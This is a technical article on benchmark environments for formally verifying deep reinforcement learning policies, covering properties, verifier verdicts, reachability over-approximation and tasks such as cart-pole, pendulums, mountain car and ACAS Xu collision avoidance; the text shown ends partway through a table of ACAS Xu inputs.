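# Benchmark environments for verifying deep reinforcement learning agents

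## What a verification benchmark is made of

Benchmark environments for verifying deep reinforcement learning agents are small simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or keeping a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Researchers use them to test verifiers, which are programs that try to prove or refute a precise statement, called a property, about a trained agent's behaviour. A shared task lets two research groups run different verifiers on the same agent and property and compare the results.

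Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error in an environment, the simulated or modelled world around it. At each time step, the agent observes the current state (for the pole: its angle, the cart's position and how fast both are changing), chooses an action, and receives a new state and a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. This process is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) defines it as a collection of time steps, states S, actions A, transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of reaching state s′ depends only on the current state s and the action a. The agent learns to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + … of future rewards.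 With γ = 0.9, every ten steps of delay reduce a reward's weight by about two thirds.

The policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions; control engineers call it a controller. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network as the policy. A table would be enough for a board game with a few hundred positions, but it can't list the infinitely many angles at which a pole can stand. Most networks in these benchmarks consist of layers that compute weighted sums of their inputs and then apply the ReLU function, max(0, z). The network outputs either one score per action, with the agent taking the highest-scoring action, or a number used directly as a command, such as an acceleration. Training adjusts the weights, and verification starts after training has ended and the weights are fixed.

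### Running episodes and proving properties

Researchers usually evaluate a trained agent by running test episodes, in which it acts from a starting state until the task ends, and reporting the average return or success rate. Each episode covers one path out of infinitely many, so conclusions from simulation depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent and cover the real ones, according to *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026). A verifier instead computes with whole sets of states, or treats the violating state as an unknown and solves for it. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts estimates made during training, which rely on samples, with formal verification, which searches the entire domain of the property.

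A policy that succeeds in nearly all its training episodes can still fail verification. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained policies for a wheeled robot with laser distance sensors and kept 780 that had succeeded in at least 96% of training episodes. Using a verifier, they found that 752 of these had sensor readings at which the policy would drive forward into an obstacle although it could have turned away. When they also checked three properties about endless turning on the spot, only two policies passed every check. These figures count whether a fault exists, so a policy fails even if the robot would hardly ever meet the reading that triggers it. Still, the 96% success threshold did not distinguish the two policies that passed from the other 778.

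Simulation has a large advantage over proof because it needs only a program that runs the environment. A proof needs a mathematical description that the verifier can handle, and large networks or complicated dynamics can make it infeasible. Falsification, a directed search for a failing run, falls between the two. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, class it among the methods with weaker guarantees, since it is good at finding bugs but cannot prove that there are none.

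### The parts

A simple example is a vehicle that drives towards a wall. Its state is x, the distance to the wall. At each step, the policy, a neural network with one ReLU neuron, outputs the distance to move, u = max(0, 0.5x − 1). The dynamics, the rule for how the state changes, are x′ = x − u, where x′ is the distance to the wall after the step. A benchmark also needs a set of starting states, such as all x from 4 to 6, a property to verify, such as x never falling to 0 or below, and a time horizon, such as three steps. The verifier takes all of this as input and returns a verdict.

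Published benchmarks have the same parts but are larger. In the adaptive cruise control task from *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), six variables describe two cars, and a network with five hidden layers of 20 neurons controls the following car. The initial gap can be anywhere between 79 and 100, and the horizon is 50 steps of length 0.1. The property requires the gap to stay at least 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. Competitions use the instance as their unit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance as one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related instances. The time limit applies to the verifier's computing time and is separate from the horizon, which counts steps of the simulated world.

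Many benchmarks leave out the dynamics, so they don't model what happens after a decision. In step-wise verification, the verifier gets a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and must determine whether any x in X has an output f(x) in Y. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. X contains the sensor readings for that situation, with a margin for noise, and Y contains every output in which "forward" scores highest.

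The wall example shows why that omission matters. Let X be all distances from 0 to 2 and let Y be any movement (u > 0). The policy outputs 0 everywhere on X, so the property holds, meaning that the vehicle stands still when it is close to the wall. Another policy that stands still up to distance 2 but moves 4 whenever it is farther away passes the same check, yet it hits the wall from x = 3.

Closed-loop verification also includes the dynamics. The verifier must determine whether any trajectory that starts in the initial set X₀ ever enters an unsafe state. It can do this by computing reachable sets step by step. The first set is R₀ = X₀, and Rₜ₊₁ contains every state that the system can enter in one step from Rₜ under the policy. If no Rₜ up to the horizon contains an unsafe state, the property holds up to the horizon. This is harder than checking a single run of the network because the network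 runs again at every step, on inputs that depend on its earlier outputs. Landers and Doryab equate the difficulty of checking t consecutive runs of a network with n neurons to that of checking a single network with t · n neurons, which raises the worst case from 2ⁿ to 2ᵗⁿ. By that count, the cruise controller's 100 hidden neurons over 50 steps amount to 5,000 neurons.

Step-wise analysis is also called "open-loop", which can be confusing because in control engineering an open-loop controller is one that ignores feedback. An agent that reacts to its sensors always runs in a closed loop in that sense, even if a researcher verifies its decisions one at a time. Step-wise tools are more mature than multi-step ones. Marzari and colleagues list the lack of standard multi-step benchmarks as an open problem for reinforcement learning. That seems a little harsh, because the yearly closed-loop competition,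 most recently covered in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), has collected tasks with neural network controllers and known equations.

### Kinds of property

A property has to be exact enough for a program to check. Manganaris and colleagues describe linear temporal logic, a common language for writing such properties. It extends "and", "or" and "not" with operators for time, such as "always" and "eventually".

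A safety property states that something bad never happens, for example that the pole's angle never leaves a given range. A single finite run in which the angle leaves that range refutes the property. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that an underpowered car in a valley eventually reaches the top of the hill. No finite run can refute this, since the car might still arrive later, so verifiers look for loops instead. If a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal, it will repeat the same loop forever. Amir and colleagues used this method to find robots that kept turning left and right on the spot. Tools commonly limit the search for loops to runs of k steps, since it has to stop somewhere.

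Robustness concerns a single decision. A policy is ε-robust at a state s₀ if π(s) = π(s₀) for every s in which no coordinate differs from s₀ by more than ε. In the video game Pong, this means that small changes to the input do not alter the paddle's move. A robust action can still be a bad one, since an agent that always accelerates is robust at every state. Marzari and colleagues warn that even when each action is sensible, a policy that is locally robust at every step can violate safety in the long run because small errors compound.

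Stability, a property from control theory, requires every trajectory that starts in some region around a target to settle at the target. The wall vehicle is a one-sided example. When x is at least 2, the policy yields x′ = 0.5x + 1, so the excess over 2 halves at each step and the vehicle approaches distance 2. When x is below 2, the vehicle does not move, so the region that leads to the target ends at 2. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere in the region, and decreasing along every trajectory. For the vehicle, (x − 2)² works because it shrinks to a quarter of its value at each step.

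Smoothness limits how abruptly commands may change. In Landers and Doryab's example from a car-racing simulator, the last two acceleration commands must not differ by more than 0.49 if the consecutive differences among the last six engine-speed readings sum to less than 0.006.

These definitions all assume a predictable environment. If the environment is random, or the agent's chosen action sometimes fails to take effect, the property can instead be a bound on a probability. One method in the same survey computes an upper bound on the chance of reaching a failure state within k steps, then uses it to find the set of starting states for which that chance stays below a chosen threshold.

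### Verdicts

The three verdicts are verified, falsified and unknown. Verified means the tool has proved the property. Falsified means it has found a counterexample, a concrete input or starting state from which the agent breaks the property. If the wall vehicle followed u = max(0, 1.5x − 1), the state x = 4 would be a counterexample, because the vehicle would move 5 and go through the wall. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Every other outcome counts as unknown, including when the tool runs out of time or memory. Papers often report the verdicts in constraint-solver terms. The solver searches for an input that violates the property, so SAT ("satisfiable") means falsified and UNSAT means verified.

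A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" for a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

In their survey, Landers and Doryab trace the difference to two ways of handling a network. Constraint-based tools split each ReLU into its two cases, where it outputs either 0 or its input, and hand the combinations to a solver. This is exact, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Abstraction-based tools push a set of inputs through the network layer by layer and accept an output set that may be larger than the true one. This is fast and sound but leaves some true properties unproved. Several current tools combine the two approaches. One is PyRAT, an entrant listed by Kaulen and colleagues. Its developers say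 it computes sound over-approximations and is complete for ReLU networks, because it can keep splitting the problem until the answer is definite.

As well as a verdict, some tools compute a preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to an unsafe output. An engineer can use its size and position to see where to retrain the agent, though computing it exactly is even harder than finding one counterexample.

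### A safe vehicle with an unknown verdict

An over-approximation is a computed set that contains every state the system can reach and possibly others. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) explains that such a set is useful because if it avoids the unsafe states, the true set inside it does too. If the larger set includes unsafe states, the true set may still avoid them, as the wall example shows.

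If x starts in [4, 6], the true reachable sets are easy to find because x′ = 0.5x + 1 on this range. The interval becomes [3, 4], then [2.5, 3], then [2.25, 2.5], so the vehicle is safe by a wide margin. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of abstraction, stores one interval for x and one for u. It bounds x − u by subtracting the largest u from the smallest x and the smallest u from the largest x.

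| Step | True set of x | Computed interval for u | Computed interval for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [4, 6] | | [4, 6] |
| 1 | [3, 4] | [1, 2] | [2, 5] |
| 2 | [2.5, 3] | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 5] |
| 3 | [2.25, 2.5] | [0, 1.5] | [−1, 5] |

The lower end of the first computed interval, 2, corresponds to a vehicle that was at distance 4 and moved 2. This is impossible because the policy moves the vehicle 2 only from distance 6, but interval arithmetic treats u and x as independent. The verifier enlarges the interval again at each later step, and by step three it includes a vehicle at distance 0.5 that moves 1.5, as if it were at distance 5. The computed interval has then grown from width 2 to width 6, while the true set has shrunk from width 2 to width 0.25.

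The verifier returns "unknown". It cannot return "verified" because [−1, 5] includes states inside the wall, and it cannot return "falsified" because no starting state in [4, 6] leads to a crash. With a horizon of two steps, it would have proved the vehicle safe.

One of several ways to tighten the bounds is to split the initial set. From [4, 5] the intervals are [2.5, 4], [1.5, 3.75], [0.625, 3.75], and from [5, 6] they are [3, 4.5], [1.75, 4], [0.75, 4]. All of them stay above 0, so a single split proves safety for three steps. At step four both halves reach down to −0.25 and the verifier has to split again, and this repeated splitting makes computing time explode on larger problems. Another way is to track the dependence between x and u with shapes such as zonotopes and polyhedra, which Landers and Doryab call relational. In the wall example, substituting the formula for u before computing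 is enough to get an exact result.

An inductive argument can cover an unlimited number of steps. If the distance x is at least 2, then the next distance, 0.5x + 1, is also at least 2, so a vehicle that starts in [4, 6] can never come closer than 2. A set that the system cannot leave once inside is called an invariant, and finding one is the usual way to prove a guarantee for all time.

The same problem occurs with real controllers, in more dimensions. According to *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023), it is well known that plugging a network verifier directly into an existing reachability tool can give overly conservative sets. The network alone can also cause this problem. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) observes that the set of outputs for a given input set usually has a complicated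 shape, so a convex enclosure is often too loose for a proof. An "unknown" in a results table may therefore be due to the tool's arithmetic as much as to the agent's behaviour.

### The common test environments

Landers and Doryab report in their survey that verification researchers generally reuse environments made for ordinary reinforcement learning research. These environments come with a simulator and a reward, but the verification team has to add the initial set, the property and, for closed-loop work, equations that its tool can process. Two papers on cart-pole may therefore treat different problems. The survey's stability entry for cart-pole, for example, concerns a polynomial approximation of the dynamics. Verification also scales poorly, and *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) remarked that evaluations of verification methods usually use simple benchmarks for that reason.

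The following table condenses the survey's list. "Bounds" stands for what Landers and Doryab call universal bounds, which are fixed limits on the commands a policy can output.

| Environment | Property type | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Safety | Pole angle stays in range; cart displacement stays in range |
| Cart-pole | Stability | Policy is stable under a degree-5 Taylor approximation of the dynamics |
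| Cart-pole | Robustness | Small input changes leave the action the same |
| Inverted pendulum | Safety | Angle never exceeds a set value |
| Mountain car | Safety | Car never goes over the left hill |
| Mountain car | Liveness | Car eventually tops the right hill |
| Mountain car | Robustness | Small input changes leave the action the same |
| Adaptive cruise control | Safety | No crash into the lead car, whatever it does |
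| Platoon of n cars | Safety | Cars never get closer than a threshold |
| Emergency braking | Safety | Car does not hit the obstacle |
| Quadcopter | Safety | No collision with any object |
| Pensieve (video streaming) | Safety | Requested resolution rises after excellent network conditions and falls after poor ones |
| Pensieve | Robustness | Decision survives arbitrary values in some inputs, or small relative changes |
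| Aurora (internet congestion) | Liveness | Sending rate eventually rises after excellent conditions and falls after poor ones |
| Pong | Robustness | Small input changes leave the action the same |
| Freeway (guiding a chicken through traffic) | Robustness | Small input changes leave the action the same |
| TORCS (car racing) | Safety | No crash into obstacles |
| TORCS | Smoothness | Commands do not change radically |
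| TORCS | Bounds | Commands stay within global limits |
| Bouncing ball | Safety | Ball never stops bouncing |

Of the 24 entries in the survey's full list, twelve are safety properties, six are robustness properties, three are liveness properties, and the other types have one each. The labels depend a good deal on wording. The requirements for Pensieve and Aurora are nearly the same, but Aurora's is classed as liveness because it includes the word "eventually". Aircraft collision avoidance is not on the list, although Marzari and colleagues use it alongside cart-pole to compare the speed of step-wise tools.

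## Balancing and climbing tasks: cart-pole, pendulums and mountain car

In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart along a straight track to balance a pole hinged to the top of the cart. Barto, Sutton and Anderson tested a learning controller on this problem in 1983, and verification researchers still use it as a standard test. Many of them start from the version in Gym, a library of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2016.

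Four numbers describe the state: the cart's position x and velocity ẋ, and the pole's angle from vertical θ and angular velocity θ̇. Every 0.02 seconds, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a force F of 10 newtons. Gym's code then computes the accelerations of the pole and the cart:

q = (F + m l θ̇² sin θ) / M

θ̈ = (g sin θ − q cos θ) / (l (4/3 − m cos² θ / M))

ẍ = q − m l θ̈ cos θ / M

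Here m is the pole's mass (0.1 kg), M the combined mass of pole and cart (1.1 kg), l half the pole's length (0.5 m) and g gravity (9.8 m/s²). In the second equation, the g sin θ term tips a leaning pole further over, and the q cos θ term pushes it back toward upright if the cart accelerates in the direction of the lean.

A cart-pole episode starts with all four state variables between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends in failure when the pole leans more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 m from the centre. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step, for at most 200 steps in Gym's first version of the task and 500 in the later one.

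The task leaves out much of what makes a real balancing robot hard to control. The agent reads the four numbers directly instead of estimating them from a camera, and nothing else moves on the track. Its goals don't conflict either, because keeping the pole up both earns the reward and counts as safe. The remaining system is small and has known equations, and most of the difficulty of a proof comes from the repeated interaction between the network and the physics.

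### Properties for the same pole

The usual safety property is that the pole's angle stays within its limit. Some researchers also limit the cart's displacement, which makes a large difference because an agent can keep the pole up while the cart drifts off the end of the track.

Stability is more demanding than either. A pole that rocks between −5° and 5° forever satisfies the angle limit but never settles. Under Gym's rules, no agent can be stable in the strict sense, because it must push with the full 10 newtons at every step, which disturbs even a perfectly upright pole on a motionless cart. A stability proof needs an agent that can also apply smaller forces.

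Robustness is awkward to check in this task too, because with only two actions, some boundary in the state space separates "push left" from "push right". A decision on that boundary is not ε-robust for any ε, however small. Balancing takes frequent small corrections in both directions, so a good agent keeps crossing the boundary. Checking single decisions is therefore informative mainly at states where the pole clearly leans to one side. The alternative is to disturb the agent with noise throughout an episode and measure how much reward it loses.

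### From ten steps to an unlimited run

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, made the proof easier with VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. The verifier then works on the tree instead of the network. In their first cart-pole experiment, the agent had to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole up, and a tree with three nodes earned the full reward of 200. Such a tree makes one comparison and pushes left or right depending on the result, which shows how easy cart-pole is to control.

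The property was that the pole, starting from Gym's usual range, never leans beyond a chosen limit. To make the proof feasible, Bastani and colleagues checked only the first ten steps and replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, proved the property in 1.5 seconds.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because a controller that did nothing would also pass a ten-step check against the 12° limit. With Gym's constants, ten steps last 0.2 seconds, after which a pole that starts at the edge of the initial range and gets no push leans only a little over 4°.

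Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, verified the neural network itself, with no time limit. Their method computes reachable sets step by step, as in the wall example, and stops when a new set lies inside the sets already computed. The union of the sets is then an invariant, and if it contains no unsafe state, the agent will never reach one.

It is hard to find sets that are tight enough to exclude the unsafe states but loose enough that no step leads outside them. Bacci and colleagues describe each set by its furthest extent in a fixed list of directions, called a template. A rectangle bounds each variable above and below, and an octagon also bounds the sums and differences of pairs of variables. For each action, an optimiser finds the furthest next state in every direction, considering only current states in which the network chooses that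 action. A table of intervals replaces the sines and cosines, so the result is still an over-approximation.

Rectangle and octagon templates over all four variables failed on every cart-pole agent, but an octagon over θ and θ̇ alone worked. A rectangle that contains states where the pole leans far right but is recovering with a fast swing to the left usually also contains states where it leans far right and is falling fast. The octagon also bounds θ + θ̇, which excludes these falling states.

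This template keeps no information about the cart, so the proof has to hold for any cart position and speed that the network might observe, which makes the result strong in that respect. However, Bacci and colleagues also removed Gym's limit on the cart's position, x, so an agent could pass by moving the cart farther and farther along the track to keep the pole up.

They trained six agents, using three reward functions and two time steps, and tested all six in both a fine-grained and a standard version of the environment. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The verifier had 300 seconds per agent.

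| Length of a time step | Agents proved safe | Average steps until the sets closed | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

The sets closed after about 0.03 seconds of simulated time in the fine-grained version and 2 seconds in the standard one. Training episodes lasted at most 8,000 steps, so each proof shows that the agent can perform for longer than it did in training. The remaining agents were neither proved safe nor shown to be unsafe, because the method stops when a computed set touches the unsafe region and cannot confirm a counterexample.

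### Stability near upright

In a second experiment, Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the cart-pole agent settles at the upright position. Both the neural network and the tree extracted from it earned the full reward of 200, but neither was stable. Bastani and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which only requires the pole to stay above a certain height. If these agents could only push at full strength, as in the first experiment, no reward could have made them stable.

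So they replaced the teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a classical method that computes pushes of any strength from the equations of motion. The tree that imitated it again had three nodes, but each leaf contained a linear formula for the force instead of a fixed push. This tree also scored 200.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function V(s) = sᵀPs, where s is the list of four state variables and P is a 4 × 4 matrix. A solver first chooses P so that V decreases along every path of the linearised system. It then searches for the largest ρ for which V also decreases everywhere in the region V(s) ≤ ρ under a more accurate model. To show that V decreases there, the solver uses sum-of-squares optimisation, which rewrites the relevant polynomial as a sum of squares and so guarantees that it is never negative.

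The computation took 3.9 seconds and gave ρ = 3.75. The resulting region contains every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero (1.7° for the angle). Another method, which checks the state space piece by piece, ran for more than ten minutes and verified a region with 10⁻¹⁵ times the volume.

For deep reinforcement learning, the result has three limits. The region that Bastani and colleagues report covers about 13% of Gym's starting range of 0.05 by volume, although the full region V(s) ≤ ρ extends somewhat beyond the reported one. The proof also concerns a degree-5 Taylor approximation of the equations and doesn't bound the approximation error. Most importantly, only one leaf of the tree applies near the upright position, so the verified controller is a single linear formula learned from a classical method. Bastani and colleagues knew of no way to verify the stability of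 a neural network policy except the piece-by-piece search.

### Single and double pendulums

An inverted pendulum has no cart. A motor at the hinge turns the pole directly with a torque T, so the state consists only of θ and θ̇. In the closed-loop competition ARCH-COMP 2026, Sasaki and colleagues use the equation

θ̈ = (g/L) sin θ + (T − cθ̇) / (mL²)

with mass m = 0.5, length L = 0.5, friction c = 0 and an artificially weak gravity of g = 1. It simplifies to θ̈ = 2 sin θ + 8T. The pole starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from vertical, which is 57° to 67°, and is already falling at up to 0.2 radians per second. The controller decides every 0.05 seconds. The property requires the angle to lie between 0 and 1 from time 0.5 to time 1, so the controller only has to lift the pole back above 57° and hold it there for half a second.

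The double pendulum has a second link hinged to the end of the first, and a motor at each hinge. With the same constants, its equations are

2θ̈₁ + θ̈₂ cos(θ₂ − θ₁) − θ̇₂² sin(θ₂ − θ₁) − 4 sin θ₁ = 8T₁

θ̈₁ cos(θ₂ − θ₁) + θ̈₂ + θ̇₁² sin(θ₂ − θ₁) − 2 sin θ₂ = 8T₂

Each link's acceleration appears in both equations, so an error in one angle soon affects everything else. Both angles and both angular velocities start between 1.0 and 1.3.

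The competition supplies two controllers for this task, named "less robust" and "more robust". These are the verdicts of the four participating tools, with computing times:

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | verified, 4.1 s | verified, 0.6 s | verified, 4.1 s | falsified, 0.03 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | unknown, 5.6 s | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s | no entry |
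| Double pendulum, more robust | falsified, 5.6 s | falsified, 1.2 s | falsified, 0.4 s | no entry |

The contradictory immrax result for the single pendulum applies to a different system, in which the controller acts continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds.

The "less robust" controller passes and the "more robust" one fails, but they are checked against different properties, so the two can't be ranked from these verdicts. The less robust controller decides every 0.05 seconds and must keep all four variables between −1.7 and 2 for one second. The more robust one decides every 0.02 seconds and must keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. A link that starts at 1.3 radians with a speed of 1.3 is well below a limit of 2, but it would pass 1.5 after 0.15 seconds unless the motor slowed it. The speeds have the same limits as the angles, so reversing the link too hard also breaks the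 property. CROWN-Reach found its counterexample by starting all four variables at 1.3, and JuliaReach found a violation from the same starting point within 18 decisions.

Proofs can also take a lot of computation when a tool has to split the initial set. For the less robust controller, CROWN-Reach split it into 225 boxes and JuliaReach into 72, although the task lasts only 20 decisions. The controllers in both pendulum tasks were trained by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy recorded actions. The results therefore test the tools on neural networks in a feedback loop, but provide little evidence about controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

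### Five hundred decisions in a row

The competition's cart-pole task uses different equations from Gym's. The network's output u sets the cart's acceleration directly, so the pole no longer pulls on the cart:

ẍ = 2u

θ̈ = (m l (g sin θ − 2u cos θ) − μθ̇) / I

The pole has mass m = 0.08 kg, length l = 0.41 m and moment of inertia I = 0.0105 kg m², and the hinge friction is μ = 0.0021. The cart's position and the pole's angle start between −0.1 and 0.1, and their velocities between −0.05 and 0.05. The agent has 8 seconds to settle the system. From 8 to 10 seconds, the position, angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero (1 mm for the cart's position and about 0.06° for the pole's angle).

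The pole's upright position is an unstable equilibrium. Near upright, the equation of motion is roughly θ̈ = 30.6 θ − 6.2 u − 0.2 θ̇, so without control a small tilt doubles about every 0.13 seconds, or every six to seven decisions. If u stays between −1 and 1, no push can stop a motionless pole from falling once it leans more than about 11.5°.

A verifier has to follow this system through 500 evaluations of the network, one every 0.02 seconds, and as in the wall example, its error at each decision carries over into the next. A controller that just meets the deadline shrinks the angle from 0.1 to 0.001 in 400 decisions, an average reduction of 1.1% per decision. If the verifier's approximations widen the computed set by the same percentage each time, the set never shrinks and the proof fails, even though the controller meets the deadline. Sasaki and colleagues likewise suggest that the high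 frequency of decisions makes the tools' results too conservative.

None of the four tools verified the task as set. CORA proved the property in 227 seconds, but only after its developers had reduced the initial range of each variable to 40% of the original. Its results table marks CartPole as verified. With four variables, the reduced set has 0.4⁴ = 2.6% of the original volume. Covering the full set would take three boxes of that size per dimension, or 81 in total. At 227 seconds each, verifying them would take about five hours, though the outer boxes might be harder because the pole starts with a greater lean.

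CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" after 6.5 seconds on an entry named "Balancing". The competition report doesn't define this name, but it almost certainly refers to CartPole. Of the twelve benchmarks, only CartPole and spacecraft docking are otherwise missing from that tool's results, and docking involves no balancing. JuliaReach and immrax list no result for CartPole. None of the tools reports a counterexample either, so it remains open whether the agent meets its specification from the whole initial set.

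### Mountain car

In mountain car, an underpowered car stands in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. The state consists of the position p and the velocity v. In Gym's version, the agent chooses a from −1 (reverse), 0 (coast) and 1 (forward), and the state changes by

v′ = v + 0.001 a − 0.0025 cos(3p)

p′ = p + v′

The valley floor is at p = −0.52 and the goal at p = 0.5. The car starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4. Its engine adds at most 0.001 to the velocity per step, while the steepest slope takes away 0.0025, so a car that only drives forward stalls and rolls back. It must first reverse up the left slope to gain speed.

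This makes mountain car the standard liveness task. Searching for a repeating run works less well here because position and velocity are continuous. A car with its engine off rocks in the valley forever but may never return to exactly the same position and velocity. A more general way to refute liveness is to find an invariant that contains a starting state and excludes the hilltop.

A verifier can prove that the car eventually reaches the goal by finding a quantity that never falls below zero and decreases by at least a fixed amount at every step until the car arrives. Distance to the goal doesn't work, because the car has to drive away from the goal first. Researchers can also set a deadline, such as 200 steps. This makes the property bounded, so a single run that misses the deadline disproves it.

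Landers and Doryab list the safety property that the car never goes over the left hill. In Gym, every agent satisfies this property, even an untrained one, because the code stops the car at p = −1.2, before it can reach the left crest at p = −1.57. The property is meaningful only if the verification team removes that barrier or forbids the car to touch it. Even then, a car that never uses its engine is safe, so the property is useful only together with the liveness property. The two conflict somewhat, since the car needs the left slope to build up speed but must not climb too far.

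### Expected reward under sensor noise

*Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied how much reward an agent can expect when its sensors are noisy. At each step, the agent sees the true state plus a random error and chooses its action from that, but the action changes the true state. In one cart-pole setting, the error in each variable was uniform between −0.2 and 0.2. For the angle, that is up to 11.5°, so an upright pole could appear to be almost at Gym's failure limit.

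Zhi and colleagues wanted guaranteed bounds on the average reward, and obtained them from a function h that assigns a number to each state. For an upper bound, h must satisfy

r + E[h(s′)] ≤ h(s)

in every state s where the episode has not ended, where r is the reward for the step and E[h(s′)] the average of h over the possible next states. On average, then, h falls at each step by at least the reward earned in that step. If h is never below K when the episode ends, the expected total reward from a starting state s₀ is at most h(s₀) − K. They call such a function an upper reward supermartingale. Reversing the inequality gives a lower bound.

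For example, suppose an agent earns 1 per step and the pole falls with probability 0.1 at each step. Let h be 10 while the pole is up and 0 after it falls. While the pole is up, r + E[h(s′)] = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which equals h(s). The same function therefore gives both an upper and a lower bound, so the expected total reward is exactly 10.

Nobody can guess h for real agents, so Zhi and colleagues trained a second neural network to represent it. They trained it on a grid of states, then checked the inequality at every grid point with a safety margin. The margin depends on how fast h, the policy and the dynamics can change between neighbouring points, and is meant to extend the result from the grid to all states. When a point failed, they added it to the training data, refined the grid and tried again, for up to an hour.

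The cart-pole policy had three layers of 200 neurons, and the mountain car policy had two such layers. For each starting state, Zhi and colleagues compared the bounds with 200 simulated episodes and report that the bounds tightly enclose the simulated results. Computing an upper bound for cart-pole took 22 to 35 minutes, depending on the noise and on how they had trained the policy, and lower bounds took slightly longer. The cart-pole computation succeeded at the first attempt with a grid spacing of 0.02 but ran out of time with a spacing of 0.04. On mountain car, more noise reduced the agent's reward but did not clearly widen the gap between the bounds.

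The safety margin assumes that the policy is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state can only cause a proportionally small change in the action. This assumption fits cart-pole and mountain car poorly because their agents choose among a few fixed actions, so their output jumps at every boundary between two actions. Averaging over the noise smooths these jumps to some extent, but the published proof relies on the continuity of the policy itself.

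A bound on the average also gives little information about the worst episodes, so Zhi and colleagues derive a second kind of bound, on the probability that an episode's total reward lies beyond a given value outside the certified range.

Both kinds of bound require episodes to end after a finite time on average, so Zhi and colleagues first checked this with an existing method. Apart from the step limit, an episode of Gym's cart-pole ends only when the agent fails, so the method applies to agents that eventually fail because of the noise. An agent that could balance the pole forever despite the noise would have no finite expected reward to bound. In mountain car, the episode ends when the car reaches the hilltop, so proving that it ends also proves liveness, meaning that the car reaches the top with probability 1 even with noisy sensors.

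## Aircraft collision avoidance: ACAS Xu and VerticalCAS

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The neural networks derived from it are among the most widely used benchmarks for step-wise verification. The system uses measurements of one nearby aircraft, the intruder, to advise its own aircraft, the ownship, whether and how to turn. It is a variant of ACAS X, a newer alternative to TCAS, the collision avoidance equipment that all large commercial aircraft must carry. VerticalCAS, a smaller related system, advises the pilot to climb or descend.

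### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS X described an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, with costs for near collisions and for unnecessary alerts. They supplied the transition probabilities themselves, so no agent had to learn by trial and error. Dynamic programming computes the expected total cost Q of each advisory a in each state s from the costs of the states that can follow:

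Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · min Q(s′, a′)

The immediate cost is c, the sum runs over all next states s′, and the minimum is over the advisories a′ available in s′. The result is a table with one score for each advisory in each state, and the best advisory in a state is the one with the lowest score.

*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) reports that the original tables took up hundreds of gigabytes. Downsampling reduced them to 2 GB, which may still be too much for certified aircraft hardware. The developers then trained neural networks to reproduce the tables' scores. These networks resemble those of a deep reinforcement learning agent in that they output one score per action. Because they are copies of a table, a fault in their behaviour can come from the table's design or from the copying.

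The system uses seven inputs. It measures angles counterclockwise, so a positive θ means that the intruder is on the left.

| Input | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| ψ | Intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| v_own | Ownship's speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
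| v_int | Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 s |
| a_prev | Previous advisory | One of five |

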